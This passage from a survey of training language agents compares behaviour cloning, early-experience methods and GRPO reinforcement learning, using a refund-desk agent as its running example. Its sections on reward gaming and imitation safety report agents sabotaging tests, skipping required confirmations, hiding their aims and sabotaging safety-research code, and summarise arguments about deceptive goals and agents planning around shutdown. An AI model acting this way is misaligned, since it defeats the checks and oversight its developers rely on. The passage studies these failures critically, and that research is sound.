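$$L_{\text{predict}}(\theta) = -\sum_{i,j} \log p_\theta(s_i^j \mid s_i, a_i^j)$$

This is the cloning loss with the environment's response as the target instead of the demonstrator's action. The model first makes one pass through these records and the demonstrator's transitions, then trains on the demonstrations in the usual way. Both stages change the same weights, and the finished agent acts without making explicit predictions. Web pages are long and full of irrelevant detail, so in the two web environments the model predicts a summary of the next page.

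The other use is reflection. The same model reads the demonstrator's action, the alternatives and the results of each, then writes a reason, *c*ᵢʲ, why the demonstrator's action was better. Training teaches it to produce the reason and then the action from the original state alone:

$$L_{\text{reflect}}(\theta) = -\sum_{i,j} \log p_\theta(c_i^j, a_i \mid s_i)$$

For example, a shopper has a $20 budget, the demonstrator clicks on a $15 blue shirt, and the alternative is a $30 red one. The agent's written reason is that the red shirt is over budget, a lesson it can apply to other products. Reflexion also has agents write about their mistakes, but it keeps the text in the prompt and requires an evaluation of each attempt.

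Some of the reasons depend on information the agent won't have. In the τ-bench example, the model's reason mentions that the wrong tool name produced an error. The training input doesn't include that error, so the agent learns to write as if it had already tried the tool. Self-distilled models similarly began to cite a "reference solution" they had not received.

### Results in eight environments

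Zhang and colleagues tested both methods on Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The eight environments included household chores, science experiments, travel planning, customer service and websites. Both methods beat cloning in all 24 combinations of model and environment, but the margins varied widely.

| Environment | Model | Cloning | Next-state prediction | Reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
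| WebShop (online shopping) | Llama 3B | 41.8 | 60.2 | 52.7 |
| TravelPlanner (trips within a budget) | Llama 8B | 17.2 | 25.0 | 32.2 |
| ScienceWorld (experiments) | Llama 8B | 54.7 | 57.0 | 68.0 |
| τ-bench retail | Llama 8B | 35.9 | 40.8 | 41.7 |
| SearchQA (questions needing several searches) | Llama 3B | 38.0 | 39.0 | 38.6 |
| WebArena-Lite (copies of real websites) | Llama 3B | 6.1 | 8.5 | 7.3 |

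The figures are success rates in per cent, except those for SearchQA, which measure how closely an answer matches the correct one. Next-state prediction helped most on WebShop, where pages respond predictably, and reflection helped most on TravelPlanner, where the agent must satisfy several constraints at once. TravelPlanner had only 45 demonstrated trips, but the researchers also ran every valid alternative at each step and recorded more than 70,000 results.

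Some of the smaller gains mean little. Reflection's gain of 1.2 points on WebArena-Lite is two tasks out of 165, and the gain of 5.8 points on τ-bench is about seven out of 115. The reflection runs may also have had more training, because they made as many passes through the data as cloning did, but with extra examples added.

The methods also helped on tasks that differed from the training data. On unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks, next-state prediction raised the 8B model's success rate from 63.3% to 78.1%, a larger gain than on familiar ones. Results on BFCLv3, a tool-use benchmark, were more mixed. Reflection raised the 8B model's average on three unfamiliar kinds of task from 6.7% to 8.0%, but all of this gain came from tasks with a lot of irrelevant data. On tasks where the agent needed to ask the user for missing information, a skill that a refund agent needs, the success rate fell from 10.7%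 to 6.7%. The 3B model improved on the same tasks, from 6.7% to 14.7%, so the harm isn't consistent.

Zhang and colleagues also report that early experience with one eighth of the WebShop demonstrations beat cloning on all of them, but according to their conference slides, only reflection did so. It scored 46.9% with about 200 of the 1,571 demonstrations, while next-state prediction scored 38.3%. Cloning on the full set scored 45.3% in this experiment but 47.3% in the main results, so it is safer to say that reflection roughly matched it. Reflection still needed far fewer demonstrations to reach that level, since cloning on one eighth of them scored only 25.8%.

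### What the comparisons explain

To test whether the reflections help simply because they contain reasoning, the researchers had the model write reasons for the demonstrator's actions without seeing any alternatives or their results. The 8B model trained on these reasons scored 25.0% on WebShop and 74.2% on ALFWorld, below the 47.3% and 80.5% from plain cloning. The researchers suggest that the reasons contained made-up facts. Training on reflections based on tried alternatives gave 58.2% and 85.2%.

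This is good evidence that unsupported reasons can do harm. But the comparison removed both considering an alternative and trying it, so it doesn't show how much each one helped. A model that compared the two shirts without clicking on either might have learned the same lesson about the budget.

The researchers also tried direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one response over another, with the demonstrator's action as the better response and the alternative as the worse one. Training collapsed within tens of steps. The best versions before the collapse scored 53.1% on WebShop and 82.8% on ALFWorld, above cloning but below both early-experience methods. However, Liu and colleagues used preference training on similar pairs before cloning and reinforcement learning, and their final agents worked well, so the collapse may be due more to the training settings than to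 the pairs.

Next-state prediction on WebShop kept improving up to eight alternative actions per state, whereas reflection's score fell from 59.4% with four to 49.6% with eight. Zhang and colleagues point out that a larger set is more likely to include another action that would succeed, which makes the demonstrator's choice harder to justify. They also doubt that such small models can compare so many outcomes at once.

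For next-state prediction in ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, the software picked these alternatives at random from the allowed actions instead of having the agent propose them. So the gains in those two environments can't depend on the agent learning from its own typical mistakes.

The records also extend only one step beyond the demonstrator's path. A refund agent's records would include the error after one wrong tool name, but not the situation the agent might reach after five mistakes in a row. DAgger covers such situations, but it needs a demonstrator to be available during training.

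### A better start for reinforcement learning

When an environment does have a reward, early experience can serve as a warm start. Zhang and colleagues ran GRPO starting from each of their trained models, with the same settings and number of steps. The table gives the 8B model's success rates before and after GRPO.

| Starting point | WebShop before (%) | WebShop after (%) | ALFWorld before (%) | ALFWorld after (%) |
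|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training on demonstrations | 0.0 | 0.8 | 25.0 | 83.6 |
| Cloning | 47.3 | 80.5 | 80.5 | 93.8 |
| Next-state prediction | 58.6 | 91.4 | 85.9 | 97.7 |
| Reflection | 58.2 | 89.8 | 85.2 | 98.5 |

The lead over cloning remained after reinforcement learning, at 9 to 11 points on WebShop. The untrained model never succeeded on WebShop, so it had almost no successes to learn from. On ALFWorld, it completed a quarter of the tasks before training and did fairly well afterwards. But a few successes can be enough, as Qwen's success rate on WebShop rose from 0.8% to 64.8%.

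### Mixed results from other teams

Liu and colleagues repeated the reflection method and found much smaller gains. With Qwen3-8B, reflection scored 86.4% on ALFWorld against 85.7% for cloning, and 30.9% on WebShop against 28.0%. With Olmo-3-7B, it scored 42.6% on ALFWorld against 62.6% for cloning. They were promoting a rival method and used one alternative per state, fewer than the two to four that Zhang and colleagues recommend. Even so, the 20-point loss with Olmo-3-7B shows that the method doesn't suit every model.

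They object that reflection still trains the model to imitate a fixed text. In their own method, the model sees the demonstrator's action and an alternative in random order, reasons about them and earns a reward for picking the demonstrator's. They then train it with behaviour cloning. This raised ALFWorld success to 89.8% with Qwen and 74.5% with Olmo. The software never carries out the alternatives, so the model can get at least some of the benefit of comparing actions without seeing their results.

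Next-state prediction has had mixed results too. *Beyond Next-Observation Prediction* (Cai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on four environments. Adding next-state prediction before cloning raised the model's success rate on ScienceWorld from 70.2% to 79.8% but lowered it on WebShop from 94.5% to 83.0%. The overall rate fell slightly, from 61.1% to 59.6%. In a separate experiment with very little cloning, next-state prediction cut ALFWorld success from 12.0% to 3.1%. After reinforcement learning, however, the model trained with next-state prediction did better than the one trained without it, at 76.8% against 74.0%.

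Cai and colleagues argue that the next state is often the wrong thing to predict because it contains whatever the environment shows. Their agent writes down what it believes and what it needs to know before acting. The software searches records of other attempts for relevant evidence, and a language model writes the answers that the agent trains on. For a refund agent, an answer might be that the payment tool rejects orders marked as returned, which is more useful than the exact wording of the next screen. The method raised the overall rate to 69.3% and beat cloning in all four environments.

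It is also unclear whether learning about the environment causes the gains at all. In *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested a method from *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) that rewards a model when its prediction of the next state is close in meaning to the true one. They trained one version on the correct next states, one on next states taken from unrelated moments, and one with rewards decided by a coin flip. The table gives results on ALFWorld when the agent could see a list of allowed actions.

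| Training | Correct predictions (%) | Tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8 | 11.5 |
| Correct next states | 57.0 | 37.3 |
| Mismatched next states | 27.3 | 34.6 |
| Random rewards | 52.8 | 30.4 |

Training on wrong targets still produced most of the improvement. Without the list of actions, the model trained on correct next states did worse than the other two trained models. All three spent far less time than the untrained model repeating the same cycle of actions, and more often considered several options before acting. Che and colleagues found a similar pattern with self-distillation.

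They didn't test the supervised training that Zhang and colleagues use, in which a wrong target might do more harm. But Zhang and colleagues report no control with mismatched states, so we can't tell from their results how much of the gain comes from knowing how the environment works.

### What the next state leaves out

An agent can learn how its tools work from the results of its actions without learning what the shop wants. If it wrongly refunds an undamaged mug, the next state reads "refund issued", just as it would after a correct refund for a cracked kettle. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes a related point about chores. Opening a cabinet may reveal a long list of irrelevant objects, while heating a mug produces one short line but may be essential to the task. The method therefore also estimates how likely the agent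 is to succeed from each predicted state, and it learns to make this estimate from a final reward.

The agent can also predict only what it could work out. A model that Gao and colleagues trained in ALFWorld exactly predicted 99.7% of the responses that followed from what the agent had already seen, but only 26% of those that revealed new objects. Similarly, a refund agent could learn that looking up an order returns a purchase date, but it would still have to look up each customer's date.

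Reflection relies on the demonstrator to judge which action is best. The prompt tells the model to justify the demonstrator's choice, even if an alternative was just as good. In one ScienceWorld example, the demonstrator connects a battery to a wire while testing whether aluminium foil conducts electricity. The model writes that it isn't sure this is relevant, then concludes that it is the most logical step. For WebArena, the researchers discarded reflections that favoured a different action and kept 3,190 reflections from 7,044 demonstrated steps. If a clerk refused a refund because of a phone call, the agent would learn a plausible but false reason.

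"Without a reward" also describes only the new data. A language model generated the τ-bench demonstrations, and Zhang and colleagues, like HALO's developers, kept only the attempts that passed an automatic check.

Most of the evidence comes from small models. The largest tests used Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-2.5-72B on WebArena-Lite, and trained only a small set of added weights. Next-state prediction raised Llama's success rate from 13.3% to 16.4% and Qwen's from 12.7% to 17.6%. The method therefore still helps at that size, but much stronger agents may gain less because they may already be able to predict how ordinary software responds.

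The practical obstacle for a shop is finding somewhere the agent can safely make mistakes. With 300 recorded refunds of eight steps each and four alternatives per step, the agent would carry out 9,600 actions that no clerk chose. Some would pay the wrong person or send a customer a rude message. The software must also restore the same starting state before each alternative, which is easy in a test database but impossible with a real customer.

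A simulator could solve both problems. DreamGym, the system in *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis*, replaces expensive practice in the real environment with a model that generates the environment's responses. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trains language models to predict such responses in seven kinds of environment, including web search, websites and Android phones. According to *PAN 2* (2026), a simulator that agents can learn from must remember the effects of earlier actions, stay consistent with what the agent has already discovered, and hold information that stays hidden until the agent acts to reveal it. For example, a simulated customer would need a fixed purchase date and a receipt to produce when asked. If the simulator made up a new date each time, the agent would learn that asking for the receipt is pointless.

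## Reinforcement learning from the agent's own attempts

A simulated customer with a fixed purchase date and a receipt also lets the shop score its agent. When a conversation ends, a program can compare the final database with the correct outcome, as τ-bench does, and give a reward of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. The agent can then practise on thousands of refunds and learn which of its own methods work, including methods that no clerk has used.

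### The demonstrator ceiling

The cloning loss is lowest when the learner gives every action the same probability as the demonstrator does. If clerks wrongly refuse 5% of one kind of valid claim, a perfect clone also refuses 5% of them, and lowering that rate would raise its loss. Always taking the most probable action would remove these random errors, and choosing among a clone's answers can make it outperform its demonstrators, as WebGPT showed. But the loss does not reward the learner for finding a better way to do the job.

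In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) base their case for reinforcement learning, a field that Sutton helped to found, largely on this. They argue that AI developers have used up most of the human data that can improve a strong model, or soon will, and that new theorems and scientific breakthroughs aren't in that data. An agent that learns by acting produces new data, which gets harder and more useful as the agent improves. Their main example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program that writes mathematical proofs for a computer to check. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated 100 million more by trial and error, and reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

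Silver and Sutton also object to rewards based on an expert's opinion of an action before anyone has seen its consequences. An expert who reads a cake recipe can't give credit for an idea they fail to appreciate, but someone who eats the cake can report whether it was good. Silver and Sutton call rewards based on actual consequences "grounded". They suggest that a model trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and that only experiments could have corrected it.

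In *Life lessons from reinforcement learning*, Wei gives a more modest reason to prefer the agent's own attempts. A model's strengths differ from a person's, so the best method for the model may not be the one a person would demonstrate.

Patel (2025), in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, accepts much of this but denies that it makes imitation a dead end. The Go program AlphaGo began with human games and still became better than any person, so those games hadn't imposed a ceiling, although AlphaZero, which began without them, was stronger. Patel adds that nobody could have trained a language model to win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by reward alone, because it needed human data to produce any attempts worth rewarding. AlphaProof also had human proofs to start from. The ceiling therefore applies to an agent that only imitates, and is a poor argument against beginning with imitation.

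### How group-relative scoring works

GRPO, the method that gave a warm start its importance in the earlier examples, belongs to a family called policy-gradient methods. These change the weights in the direction that makes high-scoring actions more likely. In its simplest form, the update for a group of *G* attempts at one task is:

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})$$

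This is behaviour cloning on the agent's own attempts, except that each attempt is weighted by its advantage *A*ᵢ, which measures how far its reward is above or below the group's average. Attempts with below-average rewards get negative weights.

Suppose the refund agent makes eight attempts at the same case and two succeed. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each success has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, or about +1.73, and each failure has an advantage of (0 − 0.25)/0.433, or about −0.58.

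| Successes out of eight | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

When only one of the eight attempts at a hard case succeeds, that attempt is reinforced most strongly. If all eight fail or all eight succeed, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from them.

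The full objective, as *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives it, has two brakes:

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big[\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big]$$

Here *ρ*ᵢ is the attempt's probability under the current weights divided by its probability under the weights that produced it. If ε is 0.2, a successful attempt stops changing the weights once its probability has risen by 20%. The last term penalises the model for moving away from a reference model, usually an earlier copy of itself, and β sets the size of the penalty.

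Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage. If the agent correctly asks for a photograph but then pays the wrong card, training makes both the request and the payment less likely. Good requests turn up more often in successful attempts, so the errors tend to cancel over many attempts, but learning this way is slow. *PACT* (Du, Luo and colleagues, 2026) names this weak credit assignment as one of the two main difficulties of training multi-turn agents by reward, along with the scarcity of rewards.

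One response is to score individual steps. *PRO-CUA* (2026) trains agents that operate a computer by clicking and typing, and uses a separate model to judge each action. A failed attempt can still be useful for training, because most of its actions may have been right.

### Getting the first success

An agent that almost never succeeds needs demonstrations or easier tasks before it can learn much from rewards. As the earlier calculation showed, a warm start can turn most groups of failures into groups with both successes and failures.

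Easier tasks can also produce groups of attempts that include both successes and failures. Suppose all eight steps of a refund must be right, and the agent gets each one right half the time. It completes only 0.4% of refunds. If the shop starts the agent two steps from the end, it succeeds a quarter of the time, and 90% of groups of eight attempts are mixed. Once the agent has learned those two steps, the shop can start it further back.

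Developers also try to avoid tasks that teach nothing. According to *SENTINEL* (2026), the DAPO method discards groups in which every attempt got the same reward and keeps sampling until it has enough groups with differing rewards. *SWE-Universe* (2026), which builds practice environments from real software projects, has the model attempt the tasks before training and removes those that are too hard or too easy. Neither method can help an agent that fails at every task.

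### DeepSeek-R1

A capable pretrained model may succeed often enough to start reinforcement learning without demonstrations. DeepSeek showed this in January 2025, and its results did much to spread training on verifiable rewards. Its researchers suspected that human examples would limit the model, partly because people often leave out the reflection and checking that a model needs to learn. So they applied GRPO directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion weights that had only been pretrained.

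The reward for this model, R1-Zero, came from fixed rules. A program checked the model's final answer to a mathematics problem or ran its code against tests. The model earned a second reward, of equal weight, for putting its reasoning between the required markers. At each of 10,400 training steps, it made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, or about 5.3 million attempts in total.

On AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human competitor's. Taking a vote among several answers raised it to 86.7%. The model's reasoning also grew much longer. The model began to check its work and try other approaches, though this training included no examples of either.

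But R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To train R1, DeepSeek therefore started again with several thousand demonstrations of readable reasoning, then alternated between reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning.

| Model | AIME 2024 (%) | Following instructions (%) | SWE-bench Verified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero (reward only) | 77.9 | 46.6 | 43.2 |
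| After the first demonstrations | 59.0 | 71.7 | 39.6 |
| After reinforcement learning on reasoning | 74.0 | 72.0 | 44.6 |
| Final R1 | 79.8 | 83.3 | 49.2 |

The model learned to follow instructions from demonstrations and learned most of its mathematics from rewards. The final model did slightly better than R1-Zero at AIME, so starting with demonstrations hadn't capped its performance. The first two rows are an uneven comparison, since a few thousand examples are a small fraction of what R1-Zero practised on.

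R1-Zero also involved some imitation. DeepSeek acknowledges that its pretraining data contained a lot of mathematics and code, as well as web pages with many answers written by OpenAI's models. R1 was not yet a language agent, since it couldn't use a search engine or a calculator. DeepSeek had also done little reinforcement learning on software engineering because each attempt took so long to evaluate.

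### Agents that work over many steps

By 2026, several teams had used rewards to train agents on long tasks. *SWE-Master* (2026), whose agents fix bugs in real software, provides the cleanest comparison with cloning. The researchers trained models with 4 billion and 32 billion weights on demonstrations, then continued with reinforcement learning. SWE-Universe gives a reward of 1 when a repair passes a project's tests and 0 otherwise. *ComputerSD* (2026) reports using GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, with rewards based only on outcomes, to train two agents that carry out tasks on a computer desktop.

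| Agent and test | Before reinforcement learning (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Master 4B, SWE-bench Verified | 27.6 | 33.4 |
| SWE-Master 32B, SWE-bench Verified | 57.8 | 61.4 |
| SWE-Master 32B, with eight attempts per problem | 70.2 | 70.8 |
| SWE-Universe's Qwen3-30B, SWE-bench Multilingual | about 32 | 42.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, desktop tasks | 40.5 | 48.2 |
| EvoCUA-8B, desktop tasks | 47.3 | 52.2 |

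Training with rewards improved every agent, but by much less than the gain on AIME. The larger SWE-Master model solved 18 more of the 500 problems than its behaviour-cloned version, though some of that difference could be chance. With eight attempts per problem, the gap shrank to three problems. This fits Verma's finding that reinforcement learning mainly made a model more reliable at what it could already do. Reliability may matter most for a shop that gets one try with each customer.

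The 42.0% for SWE-Universe's agent is the peak of its training curve, so it slightly overstates how well the method works. Neither that result nor the desktop ones include a cloned agent trained with the same effort. Rewards also don't always help much. GRPO barely improved either learner in the DAgger comparison on software problems.

Training can also collapse. *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It* (2026) attributes this to a breakdown in the structure of the agent's output rather than a lack of ability. Fine-tuning on good trajectories before reinforcement learning prevented the collapse. Mixing cloning and rewards in the same update was less reliable than alternating between them, though alternating could worsen the agent's performance on unfamiliar formats and content.

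Du and colleagues combine the two differently. Their agent attempts tasks without seeing any demonstrations, as it will have to in use. The software uses the demonstrations only when computing the update. They help evaluate the agent's attempts and supply a cloning loss that fades during training.

### Copying its own successes

A simpler method is to let the agent make many attempts and clone the successful ones. PRO-CUA calls this filtered behaviour cloning and describes it as the prevailing way to train computer-use agents, using attempts by people, a stronger model or the agent itself.

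Reinforcement learning from its own attempts can take an agent past its demonstrators. Suppose 70% of refund claims are valid and the agent can't see the purchase date. It asks for the receipt 10% of the time and then always decides correctly. Otherwise it approves the claim and is right 70% of the time. It therefore succeeds in 73% of attempts, and it asked for the receipt in 13.7% of those successes. If it learns to copy its successes perfectly, it will ask 13.7% of the time. Each round of this training multiplies the odds of asking by 1/0.7, so after ten rounds the agent asks about 80% of the time, even if none of the clerks who demonstrated the task asked that often.

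The calculation fails if the agent never asks at the start, because a filter can't select a question the agent never asked. A language model usually retains some tendency to ask from pretraining, but cloning clerks who could see the date pushes that tendency towards zero. Cloning the wrong demonstrators first can therefore remove the behaviour that rewards would later have strengthened.

Filtering also wrongly gives the most weight to tasks the agent already solves reliably. If the agent solves an easy task in all eight attempts and a hard one in only one of eight, the easy task supplies eight training examples and the hard task supplies one. GRPO would give the easy task no weight and the single success on the hard task an advantage of 2.65. A filter also keeps any unhelpful steps in a successful attempt, such as the long loops that Lauffer and colleagues had to remove.

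### Agents that set their own tasks

As an agent improves, it soon runs out of tasks at the right level of difficulty. If it succeeds at a task with probability *p*, the variance of its reward is *p*(1 − *p*), which is highest when it succeeds half the time. SENTINEL creates new tasks aimed at the agent's current weaknesses, and *SCALECUA* (2026) generates desktop tasks that a program can check, then selects among them during training.

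Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) went further in *Absolute Zero*, where one model both invents programming problems and solves them, and a Python interpreter checks the answers. The model gets no reward for inventing a problem that it always or never solves. For any other problem, the reward is one minus its average success rate, so it is highest for problems the model solves only rarely.

A refund agent could invent practice cases, such as customers with two similar orders, a missing receipt or a partial return. Running a program in Python shows what it outputs, but there is no comparable way to check whether a shop should refund an opened box of tea. If the agent also made up the answers, it would practise any misreading of the rules it already had. Tasks that an agent sets itself can give it more practice at applying rules that someone has already encoded in the checker.

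### Rewarding doubt

Rewards can correct the overconfidence that a clone learns from clerks who could see the purchase date, because the agent is rewarded for what it gets right using only the information it can see. GRPO would push the clone that approves 70% of claims at random towards approving all of them, which is right 70% of the time. If the agent ever tried asking for a receipt, GRPO would reinforce that even more strongly.

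Whether the agent learns to admit doubt depends on how the shop scores mistakes. Suppose the agent can't ask for a receipt but can pass a claim to a clerk. Passing a claim on scores 0, and a correct decision scores 1.

| Score for a wrong decision | Average score for approving | Average score for passing it on | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7 | 0 | Approve |
| −1 | 0.4 | 0 | Approve |
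| −4 | −0.5 | 0 | Pass it on |

If mistakes carry no penalty, the agent should always guess, even when it has only a 1% chance of being right. With a penalty of *c*, it should decide for itself only when its chance of being right is above *c*/(1 + *c*), which is 80% for a penalty of four. If the penalty were too large, the agent would pass on nearly everything.

The shop can also ask the agent to state a probability *q* that its decision is right, then subtract (*q* − *y*)² from its reward, where *y* is 1 if the decision was right and 0 if not. On these claims, the average penalty is 0.294 if the agent states 99% and 0.21, the lowest possible, if it states 70%, so the agent gets the most reward by stating its confidence honestly.

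A sensible-looking penalty can undo all this. If the shop deducts 0.4 for an extra message to keep conversations short, asking for the receipt earns a reward of 0.6 and guessing earns 0.7, so training favours guessing. This could do harm, as with the repeat-prescription agent, which learned under GRPO to ask fewer questions and did far worse on high-risk cases.

### When the agent games the reward

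Those are mild cases of reward gaming, in which an agent earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend. τ-bench's check can pass a return that the customer never confirmed. This inflates a few scores in testing, but in training, any attempt that skips the confirmation and still passes gets a positive advantage, so the agent may learn to skip it every time.

Coding agents have more opportunities to cheat because they can often edit the files used to test them. Verma trained an agent on about 280 real software problems, with a reward of 1 if the final tests passed. The agent could run commands freely inside a sealed-off container. Verma concluded that those commands needed a filter, partly to stop the agent from earning the reward by sabotaging the tests.

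A reward that comes from another model is even easier to exploit. DeepSeek's researchers did not use one for reasoning tasks because they had seen models learn to exploit it in long training runs. They had no alternative for helpfulness and harmlessness, but they used such rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage. They regard tasks like writing, where no reliable check exists, as an open problem for reinforcement learning. Office work has the same difficulty. According to *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026), ordinary desktop software rarely gives a reliable signal that a task is complete.

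The damage may extend beyond the task. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic gave a pretrained model documents describing ways to cheat on coding tasks, such as ending the program with a success code before the tests could run. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding environments from Anthropic's production training, chosen because they were open to such cheats.

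The model learned to cheat, as expected. At about the same point in training, its scores rose on every test of misaligned behaviour, although no one had trained it to behave in those ways. About half of its answers to questions about its goals included reasoning about hiding its real aims. When the researchers had it work on code for a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. This model's bad behaviour began with its own rewarded attempts, unlike the emergent misalignment described earlier, which came from copying bad examples.

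Ordinary safety training with chat-style requests made the model behave well in chat, but it still misbehaved in agentic tasks. Three remedies worked better: preventing the model from cheating, making the safety training more varied, and inoculation prompting, which here meant telling the model during training that exploiting the tests was acceptable. Inoculation prompting reduced misalignment by 75% to 90%, even though the model still cheated more than 99% of the time, probably because cheating with permission does not teach the model that it is dishonest.

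The researchers supplied knowledge of the cheats and chose vulnerable environments, so these figures don't estimate how often ordinary training goes wrong. They do show that reward gaming can be more than a nuisance. Inoculation still leaves the shop with an agent that cheats, so it is a backup to a sound reward. A refund desk would benefit from keeping the checker and the order database's logs out of the agent's reach, and from having people read some of the highest-scoring attempts.

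### The argument that imitation is safer

If rewards encourage any method that works, an agent that copies people might be the safer default. Cohen and Hutter (2025) go further in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, arguing that imitation probably doesn't threaten humanity's survival. No person has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would let humanity die out if they had. An AI system that did both would be a very bad imitation of a person, which becomes less likely the better its training works. Reinforcement learning instead selects actions for the reward they bring, whether or not a person would take them.

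Cohen and Hutter answer six arguments to the contrary, one of which is a version of underspecification. Krueger suggested in 2019 that "achieve this goal as well as possible" may be a simpler rule than "achieve it as a person would", so an imitator might learn the first rule and seize power to pursue the goal. They reply that even very careful human work looks nothing like seizing power to guarantee a result, so the recorded actions don't fit the first rule.

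The best known of the six is about deception. Part of a network might come to pursue a goal of its own, imitate people faithfully during training to avoid being changed, and act on its goal later. Cohen and Hutter object that nothing in imitation training would lead that part to form beliefs about a world that continues after the training step. They add that its only useful role in training would be to approve the output of whichever part computes the human action, so training would tend to replace it with something simpler or more useful. They concede that this argument isn't conclusive.

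Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, agrees with Silver and Sutton that experience will produce the most powerful agents, and finds this alarming. Byrnes argues that a language model's kindness is some evidence about how it will behave, because pretraining turns observed human behaviour directly into the model's own. An agent trained mainly on rewards does not acquire human behaviour in this way. If its reward for improving a user's fitness counts steps on a wearable tracker, it could earn reward by attaching the tracker to a paint shaker.

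Silver and Sutton anticipated part of this objection. They propose a reward that users can adjust, so that signs of human concern would lead to a correction before much harm was done, and they note that real-world trials take time, which would slow an agent's progress. They admit this doesn't guarantee good behaviour. Byrnes replies that correction works only while the agent can't foresee it, because an agent capable enough to plan around a closed cafeteria by packing lunch could also plan around programmers who might switch it off.

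Cohen and Hutter's argument is persuasive about a system that only imitates people and does so accurately, but it covers much less of what developers build. Many demonstrators are now models that were trained with rewards, and a clone's accuracy on recorded situations doesn't show what it will do in new ones. The argument also concerns extinction, and an agent can do plenty of harm short of that, as the models that copied insecure code did. The demonstrator ceiling is the harder problem. If developers want abilities that no person can demonstrate, they will add learning from experience, and the safety argument doesn't cover the result.

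GRPO's penalty for moving away from a reference model could keep an agent close to the imitator it started as, but in practice the penalty can be weak. When training R1-Zero, DeepSeek set the penalty's coefficient to 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the latest version every 400 steps, so the penalty slowed the model's drift from its starting point but did not limit how far it could eventually go.

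## Whether reinforcement learning generalises better than imitation

Suppose the refund agent was trained only on cases with a 30-day limit, and the shop then cuts the limit to 14 days and writes the new number in the agent's instructions. An agent that learned to read the limit from its instructions and one that learned the number 30 would do equally well on the training cases, but only the first will adapt to the change. The second will keep paying claims made after 14 days.

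Many researchers believe that reinforcement learning tends to produce the first kind of agent and imitation the second. The evidence is hard to interpret, partly because an agent that fails on new cases may never have learned a general skill, or may have lost one it had before training.

### Cards and street directions

The belief that reinforcement learning generalises better than imitation owes much to *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025). Chu, Zhai and colleagues first trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), then trained the resulting model further with either more SFT or reinforcement learning, using the same amount of computation for each.

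In one task, the model had to combine the numbers on four cards to make 24. During training, the jack, queen and king all counted as 10. In the test they counted as 11, 12 and 13, and the prompt gave these values. In the other task, the model followed directions through city streets. It trained with commands such as "northeast", then had to use commands such as "slightly left" in the test. Each task had a text version and a version with images.

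| Task under the new rule | Starting model (%) | After more fine-tuning (%) | After reinforcement learning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Cards, images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation, text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

The card figures are the share of games solved, and the navigation figures are the share of correct steps. The pattern was the same when appearances changed. Reinforcement learning on routes in New York raised the model's success rate in other cities from 16.7% to 77.8%, while fine-tuning on New York routes lowered it to 11.1%.

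The reward can't have taught the model to read the rule from the prompt, because always counting a jack as 10 and following the prompt's rule earned the same reward during training, just as they gave the same cloning loss. But the starting model already got 80.8% of the text navigation steps right under the unfamiliar rule. Much of the gap between the two methods arose because supervised fine-tuning destroyed that ability, probably by teaching the model to answer with compass directions whatever the prompt said. Reinforcement learning preserved the ability and slightly improved it.

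The method also relied on retries. After a wrong answer, the model received a message from an automatic checker and could try again. In a separate comparison on the text card game, training with up to ten checks raised success under the new rule by 5.99 points, compared with 0.48 points for training with a single check.

Reinforcement learning did not work without imitation either. When Chu and colleagues skipped the initial fine-tuning, the model's output was so rambling that the software couldn't find an answer to reward, and every run failed. Reinforcement learning also couldn't restore performance under the new rule when they started from a model with too much fine-tuning.

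### When longer imitation reverses the finding

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* that many tests stop imitation training too early. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on about 20,000 mathematics problems with long worked solutions from the larger Qwen3-32B, keeping only solutions with correct answers. One pass through the data gave the usual result, with a large gain in mathematics and small gains or losses elsewhere. They then trained for eight passes, or 640 steps.

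| Test | Before training (%) | After 20 steps (%) | After 640 steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 77.8 | 68.2 | 95.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 37.5 | 14.8 | 55.1 |
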